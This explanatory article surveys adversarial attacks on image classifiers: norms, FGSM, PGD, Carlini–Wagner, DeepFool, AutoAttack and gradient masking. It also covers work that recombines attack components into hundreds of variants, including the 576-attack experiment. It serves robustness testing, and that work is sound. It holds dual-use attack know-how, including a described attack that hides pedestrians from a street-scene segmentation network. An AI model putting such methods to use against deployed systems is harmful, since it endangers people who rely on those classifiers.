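# Generating large, varied sets of adversarial attacks to test image classifiers

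## Adversarial attacks and why one attack is not enough

An adversarial attack alters an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers run these attacks on purpose, because the usual measure of a classifier's robustness is the share of attacked images it still labels correctly. For years they have relied on a short list of named attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) observed that the accepted baselines were converging on a small and largely fixed set. Newer work splits the known attacks into components and recombines them into hundreds or millions of variants.

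### Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). The classifier uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. To change the label from "cat" to "dog", an attacker has to make the "dog" logit larger than the "cat" logit.

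An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explain this by treating the model as roughly linear, meaning that it multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results. If the average weight has size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by εmn. This total grows with n even though the change to each pixel stays too small to see. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01 (an invented figure), the score moves by almost 19.

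Whether such a change counts as a success depends on the threat model, which sets limits on the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the scores or the label, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Most robustness testing assumes white-box access because it is the worst case for the defender. The limit on permitted changes is usually a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm.

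### Measuring the size of a change

Four norms dominate the literature, and they can give very different distances between the same two images. Two changes to a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels illustrate this. One turns a single black pixel white, and the other shifts all 1,024 pixels by 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel, black to white | All pixels shifted by 8/255 |
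|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | Number of pixels changed | 1 | 1,024 |
| l1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 1 | 32.1 |
| l2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 1.004 |
| l-infinity | Largest change to any pixel | 1 | 0.031 |

A faint shift across the whole image and a single white dot can be practically the same size under l2. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the shift but forbids the dot, while an l0 budget of one pixel allows the dot but forbids the shift. A classifier can therefore be robust under one norm and fragile under another. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for all three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and conceded that no norm matches human eyesight exactly. The l0 count also depends partly on convention, since some researchers count a changed colour pixel once and others count each colour channel that changes.

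### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

Write x for the image, y for its true label, δ for the change and f for the function that computes the logits. The fixed-budget problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker needs a loss because "the label is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition with no slope to climb. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The minimum-norm problem is instead to

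minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the label of x + δ differing from y.

In both cases the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacks. A fixed-budget attack measures it at a single ε and has to run again for any other. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every image, so an evaluator can compute robust accuracy at every ε from one run by counting the images whose distance exceeds ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) stresses this advantage. Exact solutions exist only for small networks, so every attack in practical use is a heuristic for one of these two problems.

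### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and moves each value up or down by ε in a single step, according to the gradient's sign, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). The method is fast, but it assumes the loss is linear over the whole step, which becomes less accurate as ε grows. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for ε from 2 to 32 grey levels, so increasing ε sixteenfold made little difference.

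Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region. It then repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, projecting the result back into the region after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard fixed-budget attack and the basis of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

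The Carlini–Wagner attack addresses the minimum-norm problem. Its l2 version minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty. The penalty falls to zero once the target class has the largest logit, and the attack searches for a suitable c by bisection. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties before choosing this one. The quality of the resulting examples differed by a factor of three between the best penalty and the worst, which was cross-entropy, until then the most common suggestion.

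Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed DeepFool for the same problem. The attack treats the classifier as linear around the current image, so the boundary with each other class is a flat surface. It moves the image to the nearest boundary, recomputes the boundaries and repeats until the label changes. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.27% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 3.5% for FGSM.

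AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so users don't have to tune them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a large step size. If progress has stalled at a set checkpoint, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. APGD-CE maximises the cross-entropy loss. The targeted version, APGD-DLR, aims at nine wrong classes in turn and uses the difference of logits ratio, a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it.

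The third member is the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm method that resembles DeepFool. It pulls each step back towards the original image, so the change keeps shrinking after the label has flipped. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the fourth member, which uses no gradients. It alters a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the alteration if the classifier's scores get worse, for up to 5,000 tries in AutoAttack's setting. AutoAttack runs its members in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far, but only to save computing time. Each member works from the original image, so AutoAttack is an ensemble rather than a sequence.

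RobustBench is a public leaderboard and library of downloadable models built around this test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, at 8/255 under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2. The l2 budget, if spread evenly, allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by a little over 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models and publish any lower accuracy that another attack achieves. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these designs often obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness.

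### What a failed attack means

True robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. One successful attack proves that an image does not belong in that share, but when an attack fails, there may still be an adversarial example that it did not find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a high score may reflect a strong model or a weak attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that evaluation with AutoAttack alone offers no way to tell which.

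An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be well above the true figure. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Certification methods prove a lower bound, though usually a very loose one. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For a handwritten-digit classifier trained with certification in mind, Croce and Hein cite a proven minimum of 93.32%, and AutoAttack brought the measured accuracy down to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. The paper that introduced the classifier had reported 96.38%.

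Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so testing with PGD would be enough to show that a network was robust to all such attacks. The evidence is good for the networks they studied, but we can infer little from it about defences that spoil the gradients themselves.

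This is gradient masking, a property of some defences that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One way to cause it is to multiply both logits in the cat and dog example above by 100, to 300 and 100. Every image keeps its label, but the probability of "dog" drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each class by its error in probability, so it becomes zero too, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow.

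Defensive distillation, a training method that worked largely in this way, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to inflated inputs to the softmax. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign their chosen label to 96.4% of images.

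Their attack was adaptive, meaning that it was designed or tuned for the particular defence under test. Even AutoAttack sometimes needs such tuning. It left a defence by Xiao and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. They had noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was beating the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. This is suspicious because an attacker with more information should do better. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this happens.

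### Different attacks fool different images

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The results of the individual attacks in AutoAttack are more informative. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of the CIFAR-10 defences, labelled by designer.

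| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |

An evaluator using only APGD-CE would have rated the Pang model the most robust of the four by a wide margin, although it has no robustness at this budget. FAB breaks that model completely but fools no additional images on the Xiao model. When Croce and Hein introduced FAB, they wrote that no attack other than the exact methods is best in every case, because the best choice depends on the network, the dataset and the time available.

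The effect is less dramatic in the Wang and Zhang row, where no attack fails outright. The four together still do almost two points better than the best one, because each fools the classifier on some images that the others miss. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels ten images correctly, and an evaluator tries three attacks on it.

| Attack | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
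| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 60% |
| Average of the three | | 60% |
| Worst case for each image | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Each attack alone leaves 60% of the images correctly classified, so the average is also 60%. But an attacker with all three can use whichever one works on each image, and then only images 8, 9 and 10 are still classified correctly. The average doesn't describe any attacker, which is why Croce and colleagues count it among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that combined many attacks and defences and reported average performance over the attacks.

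Combining attacks helps when they fool different images. A fourth attack that fooled only images 1 to 4 would add nothing. Attack A also adds nothing to B and C, which together already fool images 1 to 7, even though A on its own is as strong as either of them.

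## The interchangeable parts of an attack

An evaluator who wants attacks that fool different images can wait for researchers to publish new ones or recombine the components of existing attacks. In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019) argued for recombination. They complained that attacks came out one at a time, each designed for a fixed threat model, and that even the leading software libraries offered only small collections. If researchers published components instead, each new component would yield one attack for every compatible combination of the others. Some software, such as the Python library *secml* (2019), already worked this way. It has separate interfaces for losses, optimisers, classifiers and attacks, so a user can turn a white-box attack into a black-box one by choosing an optimiser that needs no gradients.

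### An attack as a problem and a method

Assion and colleagues split every attack into a constrained optimisation problem and a method that searches for an approximate solution. The general problem is to

minimise Obj(F, D)(δ) subject to δ ∈ A,

where F is the model, D is the data supplied to the attack, δ is the change and A is the set of changes that the attacker is able to make. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign has a much smaller A than someone who can edit every pixel.

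The objective, Obj, combines three measures of the attacker's goals. Specificity concerns the output that the attacker wants, imperceptibility concerns how noticeable the change is, and scope concerns the range of images on which the same change has to work. Suppose the attacker wants the output tᵢ for image xᵢ. The usual specificity measure is the loss l(F(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ), which is small when the model gives that output. Its average over N images can serve as the scope measure, and a norm can serve as the imperceptibility measure. Adding the norm with a weight γ gives the penalty form:

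minimise (1/N) Σ l(F(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ) + γ‖δ‖ₚ subject to δ ∈ A.

The constraint form takes the norm out of the objective and limits it instead:

minimise (1/N) Σ l(F(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ) subject to δ ∈ A and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

An untargeted attack on a single image sets N to 1 and minimises the negative of the loss for the true label, which is the fixed-budget problem from the previous section.

Assion and colleagues consider the two forms close enough to treat as one, because with a suitable γ they have similar or even identical solutions. Finding a suitable γ takes work, however. L-BFGS, an attack from 2013, solves its penalty problem repeatedly while a search adjusts the weighting constant, as Carlini and Wagner describe.

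The options for each part of an attack come from a taxonomy that reflects an interest in self-driving cars (several team members worked at Volkswagen). Some options only make sense for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Untargeted; static target (one fixed output for all images); dynamic target (remove a class and keep the rest); confusion (change the size or position of a class) |
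| Scope | Individual (one image); contextual (one kind of situation, such as snow); universal (a large share of all images) |
| Imperceptibility | lp norm; attention-based (other measures of visual similarity); output (the wrong result looks plausible); detector (detection software finds nothing unusual) |
| Knowledge of the model | White-box; scores visible; limited queries; label only; no access to the output |
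| Knowledge of the data | Training data; similar data |
| Input | Digital; physical objects; limited areas of the image |
| Model used by the attack | Target model; substitute model |
| Data used by the attack | Training data; similar data; none |
| Optimisation method | First-order (gradients); second-order (curvature as well); evolution and random sampling |

*The Attack Generator* breaks five published attacks into their parts in its supplement. FGSM and PGD address the same problem with the same three goal measures and differ only in method. The Boundary Attack uses random sampling, starting from an image that the classifier already mislabels and walking along the decision boundary to reduce the size of the change. Expectation over transformation (EOT) has contextual scope because it averages its loss over many transformed copies of one image.

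Choosing one option each for specificity, scope, imperceptibility and optimisation method gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 types of attack, though the options can overlap. Before running an attack of any type, an evaluator still has to find a formula for each goal measure and a specific optimiser.

### Changing the goals of a segmentation attack

Assion and colleagues tried their scheme on two segmentation attacks that Metzen and colleagues published in 2017. Both attacks compute a single change, bounded in the l-infinity norm, that works across a whole set of street scenes. They differ only in their target labels. One makes the network output the same scene for every image. The other removes a class such as pedestrians, using target labels that fill each pedestrian's space with the nearest other class.

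The team first replaced the specificity measure. They reversed the filling rule so that pixels around a pedestrian took the pedestrian label, and the attack then made the pedestrian larger in the network's output. They kept the l-infinity limit at 15 grey levels.

They then kept the goal of removing pedestrians and replaced the norm with a flow field. In this version, δ doesn't alter the brightness of a pixel. It holds two numbers per pixel, a horizontal and a vertical displacement, and a function T(δ) warps the image accordingly. The problem becomes to

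minimise (1/N) Σ l(F(T(δ)(xᵢ)), tᵢ) + γ TV(δ),

where TV, the total variation, adds up the squared differences between the displacement of each pixel and those of its four neighbours. Smooth warping therefore costs little. Shifting the entire image by the same amount costs nothing at all, although an l-infinity norm could register a large change along every sharp edge. This swap also affected more than one component. It changed what δ contains and how the attack applies it to the image, and it turned a constraint into a penalty.

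The evidence for both new attacks consists of sample images from one network, an ICNet that the team had trained. They computed each change for a single image, so these demonstrations also had individual scope, unlike the universal attacks they were based on. The team reported no success rates or comparison with the originals. The samples show that the recombined attacks can work, but not how often they work or whether they are stronger than the originals.

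### Surfaces and travelers

Sheatsley and colleagues picked a narrower set of components and gave a formula or an algorithm for every option, so a program can generate all the combinations. They divide an attack into a surface, which determines the direction of each step, and a traveler, which moves the image. A surface consists of the model's Jacobian, a loss, a saliency map and a norm. A traveler consists of a random restart, a change of variables and an optimiser.

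**The Jacobian** is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per pixel value. The entry J_{j,i} is the rate at which the logit of class j changes as pixel value i increases. By the chain rule,

∇L = (∂L/∂f) · J,

so the gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian. PGD needs only this sum, which one backward pass provides. DeepFool needs the separate rows, as does the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an l0 attack that looks for the most influential pixels to change. Getting all the rows usually takes about one backward pass per class, a cost that Sheatsley and colleagues say researchers have largely overlooked. They use the ordinary Jacobian throughout but note that an approximation could take its place when a defence masks its gradients. Later generators also run attacks on a transformed copy of the network.

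**The loss** has four options. In the table, f_y is the logit of the true class, f_k is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The example adds a "bird" class to the cat and dog classifier from the previous section. The logits are 3 for "cat" (the true class), 1 for "dog" and 0 for "bird", with c = 1 and δ = 0.

| Loss | Formula | Example | Logits × 100 | The attacker tries to |
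|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.17 | 0.00 | raise it |
| Carlini–Wagner | ‖δ‖ₚᵖ + c · max(f_y − f_k, 0) | 2 | 200 | lower it |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | −(f_y − f_k) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎) | −0.67 | −0.67 | raise it |
| Identity | f_y | 3 | 300 | lower it |

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, so an attack that raises it does the opposite of training. Once the label is wrong, only the distance term of the Carlini–Wagner loss remains, so the attack then reduces the size of the change to the image. JSMA and DeepFool have no loss of their own, so the identity loss serves as a placeholder for them.

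**The saliency map** processes the Jacobian further. The JSMA map gives a pixel value a score of zero if raising it would push the true class and the sum of the other classes in the same direction. Otherwise the score is

|J_{y,i}| · Σ_{j≠y} J_{j,i}.

For example, if a brighter pixel lowers the true logit at a rate of 0.5 and raises the others at a combined rate of 0.8, its score is 0.4. If it raised both, its score would be zero. The DeepFool map gives DeepFool's step to the nearest decision boundary. Under l2, with w standing for J_y − J_k and k for the class with the nearest boundary, it equals

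|f_y − f_k| · w / ‖w‖₂²,

and the attack moves the image in the opposite direction. The third option leaves the gradient as it is.

**The norm** then determines how each step is distributed across the pixel values. For a gradient of (3, −4, 0) over three pixel values, the l-infinity option keeps only the signs, (1, −1, 0), so each pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves equally far. The l2 option divides the gradient by its length, giving (0.6, −0.8, 0). The l0 option changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient in absolute value, giving (0, −1, 0). This component does not cap the total change, so an evaluator can also measure the output of an l-infinity attack under l2.

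**The traveler** starts with two optional parts. Random restart adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, in the hope of avoiding a poor local optimum. Despite its name, it happens only once, at the beginning. The change of variables, from the Carlini–Wagner attack, keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping them. It writes the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and lets the optimiser adjust w, which can take any value, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

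The last part of the traveler is one of four optimisers. Here d is the direction that the surface supplies and α is the step size.

| Optimiser | Update | Known attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + αdᵢ | PGD |
| Adam | Adapts the step size separately for each pixel value | Carlini–Wagner |
| Momentum best start (MBS) | xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ηαdᵢ + (1 − η)(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), with an adaptive step size | APGD |
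| Backward SGD (BWSGD) | As SGD, but if xᵢ is already mislabelled, it then moves xᵢ₊₁ part of the way back to the original image | FAB |

### From eight known attacks to 576

The table below lists the components that make up all eight known attacks, then those of two attacks that had no name. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start.

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Random restart | Change of variables | Optimiser |
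|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Cross-entropy | None | l-infinity | No | No | SGD |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | None | l-infinity | Yes | No | SGD |
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | None | l-infinity | Yes | No | MBS |
| APGD-DLR | DLR | None | l-infinity | Yes | No | MBS |
| JSMA | Identity | JSMA | l0 | No | No | SGD |
| DeepFool | Identity | DeepFool | l2 | No | No | SGD |
| FAB | Identity | DeepFool | l2 | No | No | BWSGD |
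| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | None | l2 | No | Yes | Adam |
| Attack 227 | Cross-entropy | None | l-infinity | Yes | No | Adam |
| Attack 163 | Carlini–Wagner | None | l2 | No | No | Adam |

Replacing PGD's optimiser with MBS produces APGD-CE, and using Adam instead produces attack 227. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses its own loss, l2 steps, the change of variables and Adam. Removing the change of variables turns it into attack 163.

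With four losses, three saliency maps, three norms, two settings each for the random restart and the change of variables, and four optimisers, the number of attacks is

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576,

or 192 for each norm. Eight were known and 568 were new. The whole pool comes from just 18 options, and a fifth loss would add another 144 attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues ran all 576 and found that many of the new ones beat the known attacks.

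An earlier experiment by Croce and Hein gives an idea of how much one component can matter. They used three losses and several versions of PGD to attack 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The table compares APGD with the version of PGD that most often did best, which uses momentum and a fixed step of ε/4. The figures are average robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The Carlini–Wagner loss here is the difference between the logits, without the distance term.

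| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

In PGD with cross-entropy, changing only the optimiser gains 0.84 points, and changing only the loss, to DLR, gains 4.37. Changing both gains 6.31, which is 1.1 points more than the sum of the separate gains. A component's value therefore depends on the components it is combined with, which is a good reason to test combinations and not just rank losses and optimisers separately.

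The pool is large but covers little of Assion and colleagues' taxonomy. All 576 attacks are untargeted, work on individual images, measure the change with an lp norm and follow gradients, so they cover only one of its 144 types. Even AutoAttack lies partly outside the pool, because it includes targeted attacks and the gradient-free Square Attack.

### What the decomposition leaves out

Sheatsley and colleagues removed features from some of the known attacks to fit them into the scheme. The original Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a value of c, which would have made it far slower than the others, so they set c to 1 throughout, based on Carlini and Wagner's own tests of different values. But the right value depends on the network, because multiplying all the logits by 100 has the same effect on this loss as making c 100 times larger. They also dropped a term from FAB's update that uses the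 original image, and changed JSMA to alter single pixel values instead of pairs. They found the new JSMA at least as effective as the old one.

Special versions for other norms are also missing, such as Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack. Attack 198 combines the other components of their l2 attack with the l0 norm, but it works differently from their l0 attack, so Sheatsley and colleagues give it only a number. Swapping the norm is not enough here because the loss contains a distance term. Under l0, this term counts the altered pixels, and the count stays the same when an altered pixel moves slightly closer to its original value, so its gradient is useless.

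Even a faithful list of components omits step sizes and other settings. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, studied this problem with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which lowers ε whenever the current image fools the classifier and raises it otherwise. They made its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable. Three losses, three optimisers and two schedules gave 12 combinations rather than 18, because two of the optimisers, Adam and AdaMax, adjust their own step sizes and need no schedule.

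Mura and colleagues then tuned each combination separately for each of 12 robust networks. They ran 32 trials per combination, using earlier results to choose most of the settings, and kept the settings that gave the smallest median change. The best settings varied widely. With gradient descent, a cosine schedule and DLR, for example, the best learning rate was 0.299 on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.031, the lowest value allowed, on another.

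On five of the networks, the three best combinations included the one that the original FMN uses. With tuned settings, this combination lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.1 points more than the original attack did with its default settings. Tuning may not explain the entire gain, because the new version also takes the sign of the gradient where the original divides it by its l2 length. Still, the gain is about as large as many of the differences between combinations. Tuning took about 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack. Tuning hundreds of variants on every network would therefore multiply an already long computing time by about 35.

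Such a pool also contains combinations that can be assembled but make little sense. Random restart alters almost every pixel, so it uses up most of an l0 budget before the attack takes a step. The change of variables worked badly with l-infinity steps in Sheatsley and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that equal steps in w do not produce equal steps in the image. The slope of the tanh formula is 2p(1 − p) for a pixel of brightness p, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for one at 0.99. Very dark and very bright pixels therefore barely change, although an l-infinity budget would let them change as much as any other.

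DLR has a similar problem with two-class data, which Sheatsley and colleagues used in some of their tests outside image classification. With only two classes there is no third-largest logit, so they used the second-largest. This makes the numerator and denominator identical for every correctly classified input, so the loss stays at exactly −1 and its gradient is zero.

Other combinations are nearly duplicates. Without the term that Sheatsley and colleagues dropped, BWSGD makes the same updates as SGD until the image is mislabelled. Given the same starting point and step size, each of the 144 attacks with BWSGD therefore differs from its SGD counterpart only after finding the first adversarial example.

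## Testing every combination: the 576-attack experiment

The pool of 576 attacks is useful only if some of the 568 new ones outperform the eight known ones, so Sheatsley and colleagues ran them all on the same models. They also wanted to know whether one attack is best in every setting and which components strong attacks share.

### Datasets and models

The experiment covers seven datasets. Only three contain images, none larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The other four contain lists of measurements, such as network traffic statistics.

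| Dataset | Task | Values per input | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Recognise phishing websites | 48 | One hidden layer |
| NSL-KDD | Detect network intrusions | 41 | Two hidden layers |
| UNSW-NB15 | Detect network intrusions | 48 | One hidden layer |
| MalMem | Detect malware in memory dumps | 58 | One hidden layer |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 784 | Two convolutional layers |
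| FMNIST | Recognise items of clothing | 784 | Two convolutional layers |
| CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects | 3,072 | About a dozen convolutional layers |

The team trained each network twice, once normally and once on inputs attacked with PGD. They ran every attack for 1,000 iterations, repeated this in ten trials and reported medians. With 576 attacks and 14 models, that makes about 80,000 runs. Most attacks converged within 100 iterations, so few would have gained from a longer run.

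### Counting computing time as a cost

Some attacks take much longer than others, particularly those that need every row of the Jacobian. An attacker with limited hardware may prefer a fast attack that makes a slightly larger change. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore added time to the budget:

B = ‖δ‖ₚ + θ · T,

where T is the computing time needed to produce the adversarial example and θ sets how much time matters. Setting θ to 0 gives the usual perturbation budget.

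Suppose attack X needs a change of 0.12 and takes 0.10 units of time, while attack Y needs a change of 0.24 and takes 0.01 units of time. With θ at 0, X's score is half of Y's, so X is the better choice. With θ at 2, X scores 0.32 and Y scores 0.26, so Y is better.

The team varied θ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. That gives 21 values and, across the three norms, 63 threat models, although the paper lists 20 values. The formula adds a distance to a time, T, but the paper gives no unit or scale for T. A faster graphics card would reduce T without affecting the norm, so the same θ describes different attackers on different hardware. This problem affects all the results except those for θ = 0.

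### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

An attack's robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. One attack may have the lowest curve at small budgets and another at large ones, so Sheatsley and colleagues needed a common reference. They defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA), a theoretical attack whose accuracy at each budget b is the lowest that any attack in the pool achieves:

Acc_PEA(b) = min over all attacks A of Acc_A(b).

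On a graph, the PEA is the lower envelope of all the curves. The team ranked each attack by the area between its own curve and this envelope, so a smaller area means a better attack. The table illustrates this ranking with two invented attacks, using the average gap instead of the area.

| Budget | Attack P | Attack Q | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 10% | 2% |
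| 0.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average gap | 0.5 points | 21.5 points | |

Attack P is far better by this measure, although only Q ever fools the model on every image. An attack that left the model with the lowest accuracy at every budget would have the same curve as the PEA and an area of zero. None of the 576 attacks did this, so the pool contains no optimal attack. The area also depends on which attacks are in the pool. Adding a stronger one would lower the PEA curve and could change how the others rank, and the true worst case may be lower still.

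The PEA picks one attack for each budget and uses that attack's results for all the images, so despite its name, it does not combine attacks image by image. In the ten-image example from the first section, the PEA would therefore give 60%, although the three attacks together left only 30%. The attack frontier would reflect this difference because it keeps the smallest successful change for each image.

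### Smaller budgets on MNIST

Before using areas, the team tried a more traditional measure on the normally trained MNIST network. They recorded the smallest budget at which each attack pushed accuracy below 1%, ignoring computing time. They then compared the 192 attacks for each norm with the known attacks for that norm.

| Norm | Best known attack | Its budget | Best new attack | Its budget | Saving |
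|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | JSMA | 0.17 | 171 (DLR, no saliency map, Adam) | 0.10 | 41% |
| l2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | 460 (DLR, no saliency map, MBS) | 0.12 | 50% |
| l-infinity | APGD-DLR | 0.24 | 449 (cross-entropy, DeepFool map, MBS) | 0.22 | 8% |

None of the three winning attacks uses random restart or the change of variables. The budgets are normalised, so if the l0 figure is a share of the 784 pixels, attack 171 has to alter about 78 pixels and JSMA about 133.

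The known attacks often ranked well below the top. Carlini–Wagner ranked 69th of 192, and PGD ranked 49th with a budget of 0.29. JSMA ranked 30th according to the tables and 32nd according to the text, but six attacks tied at its budget, so the difference means little.

Some of the winning attacks closely resemble existing ones. Attack 532, which ties with attack 460 at a budget of 0.12, has the same components as APGD-DLR except that it takes l2 steps. AutoAttack already runs APGD with l2 steps when the budget is measured in l2. Attack 8, which ties for first place under l-infinity, has DeepFool's components with l-infinity steps, and Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool has versions for other norms. The 50% saving, which is relative to a version of Carlini–Wagner without its search for the constant c, therefore doesn't show how much the pool improves on the best existing l2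 attacks.

The two unnamed attacks from the previous section show that small changes can help or hurt an attack. Removing the change of variables from Carlini–Wagner produces attack 163 and reduces the budget from 0.24 to 0.17. Adding the Adam optimiser to PGD produces attack 227 and increases the budget from 0.29 to 0.36.

### Why DeepFool and FAB appear to fail

DeepFool and FAB have excellent robustness curves on MNIST, with accuracy falling almost vertically after a near-zero change to the images. But neither attack gets accuracy below 1%, so both are treated as needing an infinite budget and rank 136th and 137th.

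They behave like attack P in the invented example. With 10,000 test images, an attack that leaves 101 of them correctly classified fails this test, however small its changes to the other 9,899, while an attack that leaves 99 passes even if it needs enormous changes. The result depends on the few images that are hardest to attack, which makes it a poor guide to an attack's strength on the rest. Sheatsley and colleagues were puzzled by the result and called the criterion crude, which is why they preferred the area.

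The paper does not explain why the two attacks stall. One possible cause is that the length of DeepFool's steps is proportional to the gap between the logits of the true class and its nearest rival. The steps therefore shrink as the image approaches the decision boundary, and some images may never cross it. The original DeepFool overshoots slightly to avoid this.

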